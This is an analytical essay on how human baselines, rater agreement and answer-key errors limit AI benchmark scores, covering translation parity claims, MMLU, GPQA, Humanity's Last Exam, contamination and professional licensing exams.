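If two raters correlate at r, the true scores account for 2r/(1 + r) of the variance in their average. For r = 0.64, this is 0.78. A perfect scorer would correlate with the average at √0.78 = 0.88, which Uto calls the theoretical ceiling. A model with errors as large as one human rater's would reach √(0.64 × 0.78) = 0.71, the "human-like" ceiling. Both ceilings are higher than the raters' correlation with each other, 0.64.

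Uto calculated these figures for ASAP, a set of English essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners marked on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded scores that counts large differences more than small ones.

| Average agreement | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
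| Model with errors as large as one rater's | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Scoring model based on BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The stronger models' results come from slightly different set-ups, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, on ELLIPSE the better model scores far above the agreement between raters (0.501), but it has covered only about 58% of the distance from there to the perfect model's 0.816. Someone who took the raters' agreement for the limit would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

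Uto also warns that raters may share a bias. If both give extra credit for length, for instance, averaging their marks does not remove the bias, and a perfect scorer would do worse than the formula predicts. A model trained on such marks could learn to reward length too, and so do better than the perfect scorer.

### A human translation as the answer key

Researchers have traditionally scored machine translation with measures such as BLEU and ChrF, which count how many words or characters a translation shares with a reference, a person's translation of the same text. These measures become less reliable when the system's translation is better than the reference.

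*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects texts that are difficult for translation models. One is the Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?", which asks for the English word for "formaggio". Most of the models tested wrote "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. The correct translation leaves "formaggio" in Italian.

If a hurried translator had made the models' mistake and that version had become the reference, the mistaken translation would score 1.0 on the word-overlap F1 that SQuAD uses. The correct translation would score 0.86, because it shares six of its seven words with the reference. "How do you say cheese on English?" would also score 0.86, although it repeats the mistake and adds another.

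Even with a flawless reference, an overlap metric would penalise good translations that use different words. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) proposes scoring a text against several references instead of one, which reduces this problem. But under a pure overlap metric, only a copy of a reference can get full marks. The human translation used as the reference scores 100 by definition and no system can score more, so human performance does limit model scores here, but only because of the scoring rule. On *Last Translation Benchmark*, the human translations have a ChrF of 100 and the best model has 58.8, but we can't tell from these scores alone which translations are better.

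Newer automatic measures, such as COMET, are trained to predict human ratings, and some need no reference translation. They remove the built-in limit, but their quality depends on the people who gave the ratings. The quality of direct human evaluation, which researchers used when they first claimed that machines had caught up with translators, also depends on the judges.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

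In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018), defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the system's translations and of human ones. It states that parity does not mean the system is better.

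This definition makes parity easier to reach with a weaker test. Suppose judges prefer the human translation in 55% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points, so the preference usually won't be statistically significant and the result will count as parity. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the preference will almost always be significant. Judges who can't tell good translations from mediocre ones also make a finding of parity more likely.

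Two groups re-evaluated the Microsoft translations later that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), suspected that the original judges had missed differences because they rated sentences in isolation. A system might translate an app's name differently in consecutive sentences, and each sentence would look fine by itself. The researchers asked professional translators to compare the system's output with the human translation, both sentence by sentence and as whole documents. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole documents.

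*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined the judges' skill and the origin of the texts as well as the missing context. Part of the "Chinese" test material was English news that had been translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language's phrasing, which makes it easier to translate back. Toral and colleagues found that the system had not reached parity on texts originally written in Chinese. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing between human and machine translations.

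*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) drew on these results to recommend using professional translators as judges, showing them whole documents, and testing on texts originally written in the source language. This advice was also relevant to the 2019 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which had produced new claims of parity and even of superhuman translation. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated the evaluation for three language directions with more context and more proficient judges, and rejected every claim except that of parity for English into German.

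The re-evaluations are good evidence that the 2018 system was worse than professional translators. They aren't evidence that human performance is a limit, and the surviving claim is a reason to doubt that it is. An evaluation whose judges are too poor to detect when a translator is better would also struggle to detect when a system is better.

The claims were also narrow. *On "Human Parity" and "Super Human Performance" in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Poibeau, 2022) objects that systems had reached parity only for a few languages, on specific kinds of documents and with very literal translations, while human translation involves much more.

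### Translations at WMT from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 the usual test texts had become too easy. Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that human judges at that year's WMT almost always gave the top systems between 90 and 100 points out of 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), who organised the next round, called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

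Zouhar and colleagues reproduce a typical passage from the 2026 competition, an English quotation, apparently about a racehorse, to be translated into Czech. In the human evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human translator 90 each, and Google Translate 70. Zouhar and colleagues consider most of the marked errors matters of taste. The passage illustrates how human judges can score a model's translation above a human reference, though one passage can't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better translator. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks the human references in past WMT evaluations against the competing systems, and its title says the references are no longer the best translations.

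Machine output has also become part of the standard for judging machine translation. According to WMT (2026), any references in its 2026 quality-scoring task are machine translations that people corrected or that a program selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation that year covered 48 systems and more than 100,000 ratings, and that one of the competitors was a set of these automatically selected "pseudo-references".

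The 2026 entries also included translations that people wrote from scratch and machine translations that people had corrected. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank all the entries. The corrected translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and the translations from scratch averaged 13.3. If these rankings are right, many systems now translate better than a person working alone, and a person can still improve on the machine's version. But the language model may instead rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output tends to. The FACET paper acknowledges that only human ratings could separate the two explanations.

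People translated difficult texts clearly better than models did. *Last Translation Benchmark* has 3,456 items in 109 languages, each with rules that a correct translation must satisfy. In September 2026, human translations satisfied all the rules on about 99% of the items in its evaluation set, compared with about 44% for the best of 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Neither figure describes ordinary translation. The benchmark accepted an item only if all but two of up to ten models failed it and the contributor's own translation passed. The contributor also had the large advantage of writing the rules. To check whether the human translations were better, Zouhar and colleagues had 22 other people rate a sample of 317 items. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 points and Gemini's 77.0. After reading the rules, they gave the human translations 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1.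 The human lead is therefore real on these items, but its size depends on whether the raters have read the rules.

The models seem to fail mainly at detecting the difficulty. When language models received the rules before translating, their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some rules nearly supply the answer, for example by stating that "babka" means a pastry, but others only require a creative pun, which the model still has to find.

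### Automatic judges that match human judges

The human baseline for automatic measures of translation quality is how well one human evaluator predicts another's ratings. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) calculated it for seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*. As the standard, they used ratings from experienced annotators who mark and classify each error, and they compared other human evaluators and automatic measures against it. No person's ratings counted towards more than one evaluator, since that would have inflated human agreement.

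In 2020, the human evaluators who used the same detailed method as the standard ranked highest. In later years, automatic measures often matched or passed human evaluators. On the 2024 English–Spanish test, the best automatic measure scored 86.1 at ranking the systems correctly, and the human evaluator, who used a simpler rating method, scored 80.1. The best automatic measure scored 69.2 at ranking different translations of the same passage, and the human scored 63.8.

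The calculation with the two annotators predicts results like these. A measure less noisy than a single rater will agree with the standard more than a second rater does. But a measure can also reach higher agreement by learning the habits of the people who set the standard, and Proietti and colleagues argue that current tests can't distinguish between these two causes. They cite a measure that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had tuned it to the particular raters.

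They give other reasons for caution. One of their test sets has only 145 passages. The method for comparing translations of a single passage favours continuous scores over the whole-number ratings and error counts that people give. The most telling result is that, on the 2024 test, a measure of fluency alone ranked systems as well as the human evaluator did, and ranked translations of a single passage better. Either the translations differed in little except fluency, or the ratings used as the standard rewarded little else. Either way, the test was too easy to show whether an automatic judge can detect a change of meaning.

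*Last Translation Benchmark* provides the harder test, and the automatic judges do badly on it. Zouhar and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the translations with the human raters' ranking, on a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Checking the written rules with a language model scored 90.5. Asking language models for a general quality score reached 34.9, and measures such as COMET and ChrF averaged 16.2. One version of COMET that uses no reference translation ranked the human translations below those of all 29 models. It gave the top rank to a system called Lara, which satisfied the rules on about 2% of the items.

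Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that progress now depends on ratings from skilled linguists. Written rules reduce the skill a judge needs. One item in the benchmark reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", and the leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for women. A judge without a rule for this item, human or machine, may overlook the mistake for the same reason the models made it. With a written rule that the nurses are men, anyone who can recognise the feminine word can mark the translation wrong, even if they couldn't have translated the sentence themselves. But the rule covers only that mistake, so a translation can pass it and still be bad.

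## MMLU and GPQA: expert scores and errors in the answer key

Exam questions, unlike translations, mostly have one right answer, so a benchmark's makers can measure how often specialists match the answer key. MMLU and GPQA are the best-known benchmarks of this kind, and models have exceeded the expert score on both. A perfect test-taker's score would depend on how many answers in the key are right, not on how well experts do.

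### MMLU's estimated experts

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free websites, and some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Crowdworkers scored 34.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so they did about as well as someone who knows 13% of the answers and guesses the rest.

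Hendrycks and colleagues estimated an expert score of 89.8% on MMLU without having experts take the test. They used the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% in medical licensing. Where they had no figure, they made what they call an "educated guess".

This figure is the score expected of someone who almost certainly doesn't exist, a person in the top 5% of candidates in virology, accounting, formal logic and 54 other subjects at once. It is very high for an individual, but it is not a maximum, because a team made up of the best candidate in each subject would do better.

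GPT-3, the strongest general-purpose model of 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Expert forecasters then predicted 63.4% for June 2023, but Chinchilla reached 67.6% more than a year early (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Leading models now score above 90% (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). That is higher than the estimated expert score, but the estimate rests partly on guesses, so it can't show by how much models have passed real experts.

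### GPQA's measured specialists

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in 2023, and they also tested people on it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. "Google-proof" means that searching the web should not be enough to find the answer. People at PhD level in the relevant field got 65% right, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government collection of tests. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% with unrestricted web access, according to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, while guessing gives 25%.

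A specialist can disagree with the key because either the specialist or the key is wrong. LabIndex gives a second figure of 74%, which excludes clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. The other 26% of answers are some mixture of mistakes the specialists did not recognise and faults in the questions.

Most reported model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, a question was included only if the specialists who checked it answered correctly and at most one of three non-specialists did. This rule removes many doubtful questions, but it also makes these specialists' and non-specialists' own scores on Diamond hard to interpret.

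Suppose specialists have a 90% chance of being right on each question in half of a benchmark and a 40% chance on each question in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two specialists answer every question independently, and the makers keep only the questions that both got right, which are about 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. The two specialists have a perfect score on the remaining questions by construction. A new specialist with the same knowledge would score about 82% on them, up from 65%, because the filter removed most of the harder questions.

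The specialists' published score on Diamond is 81.2%, so the selection must have included some questions that a specialist missed, perhaps where the specialist later conceded the mistake. Selection still biases their score upward, so new specialists would probably score lower. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), on the website Inside Job, lists 69.7% for PhD-level experts without giving a source. If those experts' answers played no part in choosing the questions, the 11.5-point difference is about what one would expect from selection. Selection affects the non-specialists' score even more, because the rule caps it at one third, however much they know.

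Some evaluators mix up the two sets. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* states that experts reach 65% on "the most challenging 198 questions", but 65% is their score on all 448. Comparing it with a model's Diamond score overstates the model's lead over experts by about 16 points if the correct Diamond baseline is 81.2%, or about 5 points if it is 69.7%.

### Scores above the specialists

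In Vals AI's tests on Diamond, GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%, the first version of GPT-4o scored 50.3%, and o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, scored 73.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.1%, above the specialists. R&D World reports that the best result of 2025 was 93%, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured 95.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The highest score listed in LLM Reference's *GPQA* is 96.4%, for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

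A score of 96.4% means about seven wrong answers in 198, while the specialists' 81.2% means 37. Sampling error can't explain that gap, and neither can the choice of baseline, since even the specialists' highest score is 15 points behind. Low effort by crowdworkers explains some of the results on earlier benchmarks, but not this one. Unless contamination produced the scores, a single model is now better at these questions in all three fields than typical specialists are in their own.

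### What a perfect test-taker would score

Someone who knew every answer would still lose points where the key is wrong. If a share e of the questions is faulty, and a perfect test-taker matches the key on a share g of those, the highest score that knowledge alone can earn is 1 − e + eg. If the key lists a wrong answer for 6.5% of the questions, g is zero and the maximum is 93.5%. If each of those questions instead has two correct options and the key lists only one, g is about a half and the maximum is about 96.8%.

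The 6.5% comes from MMLU. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects and had 14 experts check all 5,700, tracing them to their original source where they could. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. After weighting each subject by its number of questions, the researchers estimate 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, so the subjects with the highest fault rates must tend to have fewer questions.

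Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions, including a wrong key in about a third. In one question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. In a formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C incorrect, although the brackets don't change the meaning.

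MMLU's maximum is probably somewhat above 93.5%, because the 6.49% includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers. Either way, it is higher than the expert estimate of 89.8%. A model that scored well above the maximum would have to match the key's errors, whether by memorising them, guessing what the question's author had in mind, or sharing some of the author's misconceptions.

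Gema and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing scores on sound and faulty questions. Models usually did worse on the faulty ones, as expected without memorisation, but in professional law and formal logic some did as well or better. The law scores may not reflect memorisation, since many of those questions are faulty only because they don't specify US law, and a model that assumes US law will often pick the intended answer. The formal logic scores are more suggestive of memorisation because many of the answers in the key are wrong.

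Correcting the key can also change which model looks best. When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. This change is less dramatic than it seems, because there were only 43 sound questions and the joint leaders got 40 right, one more than the models in joint fifth place.

LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond's questions, or 16, may be invalid. If all 16 had wrong keys, a perfect test-taker would score 92%, and a model that missed only seven questions must have given the key's wrong answer on at least nine of the 16. It seems more likely that most of the 16 are sound, or flawed in a way that leaves the intended answer easy to guess.

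### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how making a benchmark difficult can introduce errors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics, from nearly 1,000 specialists, with a prize pool of $500,000. A question with a short written answer passed the first stage only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this stage.

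A filter that keeps only questions models get wrong will tend to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly will not match the key. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts used a question with a wrong key, and that no model ever matched one. All 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 survivors. Expert reviewers then had to find them, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

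Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on who checks and what counts as an error. The organisers had students from leading US universities work through 200 randomly chosen questions in full, and passed each objection between the student, the question's author and the organisers until they agreed. They removed or revised other questions with problems like those the audit had found, then repeated the audit on 200 new ones. Phan and colleagues report a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

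FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the review found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

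Phan and colleagues reply with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. They found 18% disagreement when several reviewers discussed each question and its author could respond, and 25% when one reviewer's dissent was enough to count. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that resolved the disagreement and that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues also note that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. The 25% figure may be too high for these reasons, but 18% may be too low, because an author defending a question has a stake in the outcome.

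The most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all of HLE. This project by the Chinese company Alibaba combined outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by Alibaba's own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More than the 27% accepted unchanged was usable, because many revisions corrected only the worked explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. Many of the uncertain questions were in fields such as the humanities, where the checkers could not establish an answer either way.

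The effect on model scores shows how many revisions mattered. The table gives percentage accuracy on the text-only questions. "Revised questions" are those where the question or the answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
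| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

If only the revised questions changed, their share of the benchmark is the overall gain divided by the gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and the result is nearly the same for most of the other models. So Zhai and colleagues made changes that affect scoring to about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key is lower.

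One corrected question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question is how often the draft is accepted when the same model fills both roles. The original key had "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The corrected answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer might defend the original answer, but under that key a model could lose the point by applying the theory correctly.

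The corrected scores may overstate model performance because models helped to find the errors. The checkers were more likely to notice a wrong key when models disagreed with it than when models made the same mistake. That would raise model scores even if every correction were right.

An error rate of 15.4% would put the maximum score on HLE at around 85%, plus whatever a perfect test-taker gains on questions that are merely unclear. Phan and colleagues plan an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach that level. Benchmarks with other formats also contain errors. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. According to Backlist, an audit of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath corrected 42% of its problems. Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so *Fantastic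 Bugs* (2025) uses a statistical method to choose which ones experts should review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it selected were faulty.

### Contamination

MMLU's questions came from public websites, and GPQA is public, so a model may have been trained on the questions and their answers. If a model has memorised a share m of a benchmark and answers the rest with accuracy a, it scores m + (1 − m)a. A model that was only as accurate as the specialists (81.2%) would need to have memorised 81% of the Diamond questions to score 96.4%. A model that had memorised a fifth of them would still need to answer 95.5% of the others correctly to reach that score.

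A little contamination therefore changes the conclusion very little. But all 198 questions are in one small file, and a model that trained on the file may have seen every one, so the calculation can't rule contamination out. The difference that reasoning makes is better evidence. In Vals AI's tests, Grok 4 Fast scored 85.4% in its reasoning mode and 62.1% without it, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% and 79.6%. A model shouldn't need to reason to recall a memorised letter, so those extra points probably come from working the problem out. (One preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did better without reasoning, so the pattern has exceptions.)

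A more direct test is to write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. If a model does much worse on the new ones, its old score probably came partly from memorization. But matching is difficult, and a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder or contain more errors. *VeRA* (2026) automates the writing for competition mathematics, producing variants of existing problems and a program that calculates each answer. Experts audited 220 items, 11 of which were only rewordings, and found no errors.

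Finding no errors in 209 new variants does not prove that the error rate is zero. *VeRA* reports an upper bound of 1.4%, the rate at which the chance of drawing 209 sound variants, (1 − 0.014)²⁰⁹, is about 5%. But variants of one problem share a program and may share its bugs. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%, which is still far below the error rates found in audits of MMLU and HLE.

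Another method is to keep some questions secret, as HLE's organisers do. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public questions or been tuned to them.

The errors in HLE also help test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the published key would repeat its mistakes. On the revised questions in the table, GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% against the original versions and 52.5% against the corrected ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.9% on the corrected questions, almost the same as its 48.2% on the whole corrected benchmark, although memorising the original key would mostly have lowered its score on those questions. The revised questions may be easier than average, since some passed the filter only because of their errors, and the models' role in the checking also favours them. Even so, memorised answers don't seem to explain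 much of these models' scores.

HLE scores had risen quickly by then, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, compare this to cramming for the exam and conclude that the models have only become better at the kinds of questions it contains. Memorizing the answer key would not help a model answer correctly where the key is wrong, but practice on similar questions might. Testing the model on a private set or on parallel questions would not reveal the effect of that practice, because both contain the same kinds of questions.

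### Questions that no longer separate models

Evaluators have largely stopped using GPQA. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated". Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy test, along with the full HLE and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The company's main index now has nine other tests, including five private ones and a public selection of 1,000 HLE questions.

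A benchmark saturates when its questions no longer distinguish between models. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) define the usefulness of a question as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't help show which model is better. A fully leaked question, with z equal to 1, is useless at any difficulty.

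A standard formula from educational testing gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly as 1/(1 + e^(θ − c)), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the model's ability. The chance is 50% when the two are equal. Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.5 on this scale. If the weaker one scores 50% on a benchmark of 198 equally difficult questions, the stronger one should score 62%, a lead of 24 questions. If the weaker one scores 96%, the same difference in ability gives a lead of three questions, which could be due to chance. First and ninth place on Vals AI's final table are four questions apart.

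Errors in the answer key make this worse. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of the ones they still miss, and a better model is more likely to lose the point on a question with a wrong key. A plateau at 96% may therefore be due more to faults in the last seven questions than to the models' limits.

Esposito and Zhang call the problem a "benchmark ceiling", a limit on the test rather than on what it measures. They argue that replacing worn-out questions will become steadily more expensive, because only a small group of experts can write questions hard enough for the best models. They assume this rising cost in their model and support the assumption with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals doing AI training and evaluation work. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those who did the most difficult quarter of tasks than for those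 who did the easiest quarter.

The data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would benefit if AI developers believed they were scarce. The data also cover evaluation and training work in general, not the writing of benchmark questions, so they support the argument only indirectly. Hard questions plausibly cost more when an expert has to know the answer in advance. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can instead use problems nobody has solved, if a computer can check a proposed solution.

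## Bar exams, medical cases and accounting: comparisons with professionals

Many of MMLU's questions came from practice material for exams that decide who may enter a profession. Large numbers of candidates take the real exams and want to pass, so their scores are less likely than crowdworkers' scores to reflect low effort. Since 2023, researchers have compared models with lawyers, doctors and accountants, first on exams like these and later on tasks closer to daily work.

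### What a licensing exam measures

A licensing exam supports a yes-or-no decision. Mehrens writes in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests* that the question is whether a candidate has the minimum competence needed to keep clients from harm. *The Bar Examiner* describes bar exams, which US lawyers must pass, as protection for the public. It also quotes testing standards that such exams should not be so strict that they shut out qualified people.

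The pass mark follows from this purpose. HumRRO's *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams* recommends consulting experienced workers who know colleagues at or near the minimum standard. They discuss the standard, then each makes a final judgement alone, and an analyst calculates a pass mark from those judgements.

An exam needs to be most precise around the pass mark. If a competent medical student fails, the student's career suffers, as *Measurement precision at the cut-score* (2020) points out, and if an incompetent one passes, patients may suffer. Precision far above the pass mark has no such value, and exams provide little of it. Suppose a candidate gets a share p of n equally difficult questions right. Under the standard testing formula from the previous section, the standard error of the candidate's estimated ability is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 200 questions, this is 0.14 for someone who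 gets half of them right and 0.51, about three and a half times as large, for someone who gets 98% right.

### GPT-4 and the Uniform Bar Exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the writing, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270.

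The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's figure roughly matches an unofficial chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

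About 23% of July candidates are repeating the exam. To exclude them, Martínez used official figures to put the average first-time score at 287.6, estimated the spread of scores from New York's pass rate, and assumed that scores follow a normal distribution. Martínez then removed everyone below 270 from that distribution to get a comparison with people who passed.

| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
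|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 score with a different comparison group. The paper's abstract puts that score at the 48th percentile of people who passed, while its results section puts it at the 45th. A rough check supports the lower figure. If the average is 287.6 and 298 is at the 62nd percentile, the standard deviation is about 34, and about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270. Of every 100 candidates, GPT-4 outscores 62, including the 30 who fail, so it outscores 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%.

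The writing percentile in the bottom row is less reliable because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the writing, even though a candidate can pass with 130 on the writing and 145 on multiple choice.

The writing score of 140 is itself doubtful. Official graders are trained, use a detailed marking guide and first mark a set of practice essays blind. The researchers who tested GPT-4 were lawyers, but they reported no training in bar exam grading and no marking guide. They compared its essays with sample answers from Maryland candidates who passed but whose exact marks are unknown. Independent lawyers who graded some of the essays blind gave equal or higher marks, though presumably also without a guide. Martínez calculates that if the true writing score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the writing half.

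When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right, close to the original 75.7%. But the score depends on the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and a carefully written prompt. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed, and its 28-point margin is too large for plausible grading errors to erase. It was probably about as good at the exam as a typical new lawyer, with better recall of legal rules and worse writing. This was still a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which Martínez places at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

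Even a true 90th percentile on the bar exam would have been weaker evidence of ability than it seems. Martínez notes that candidates have little professional reason to score above the pass mark, so many presumably stop studying once they expect to pass. On the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, a higher score can get a candidate into a more selective school, so entrance exams are a better measure of ability near the top of the range. GPT-4's results on entrance exams were also uneven. On the writing section of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, it scored at about the 54th percentile, no higher than GPT-3.5.

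Models have since far outscored the typical candidate on at least one set of professional questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that a Gemini model got 97.4% of US medical licensing questions right in a study in Nature Medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues had put the score of a 95th-percentile candidate on the real exam at about 87%. The questions differ, so the ten-point gap is approximate, but very few doctors can have scored 97% on such an exam.

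The same study shows that a high exam score does not establish which system is best for patients. Gemini led on the exam questions but scored 79.3% in open-ended medical conversations, where the GPT model scored 88.0%. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, scored 89.6% on the exam questions and 62.6% in the conversations.

### Doctors and a reasoning model

The most extensive comparison with doctors is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026). They tested o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's reasoning models from late 2024, in six experiments. Hundreds of physicians provided the human scores, mostly in earlier studies that used the same cases.

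One experiment tested a language model on 143 diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, whose puzzles researchers have used to test medical software since the 1950s. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On a subset of 101 cases, it did better than physicians had. The published solutions might have been in its training data, but its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

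o1-preview's largest lead over physicians was in management, which means deciding what to do next for a patient. In five written cases, its median score was 89%, while physicians who could use their normal reference sources had a median of 34%. The scoring guide came from 25 experts. A doctor may treat patients well and still not write down most of what 25 colleagues would mention between them, so 34% probably understates how well these doctors manage patients. The comparison is still fair for written answers, and the model's were much more complete.

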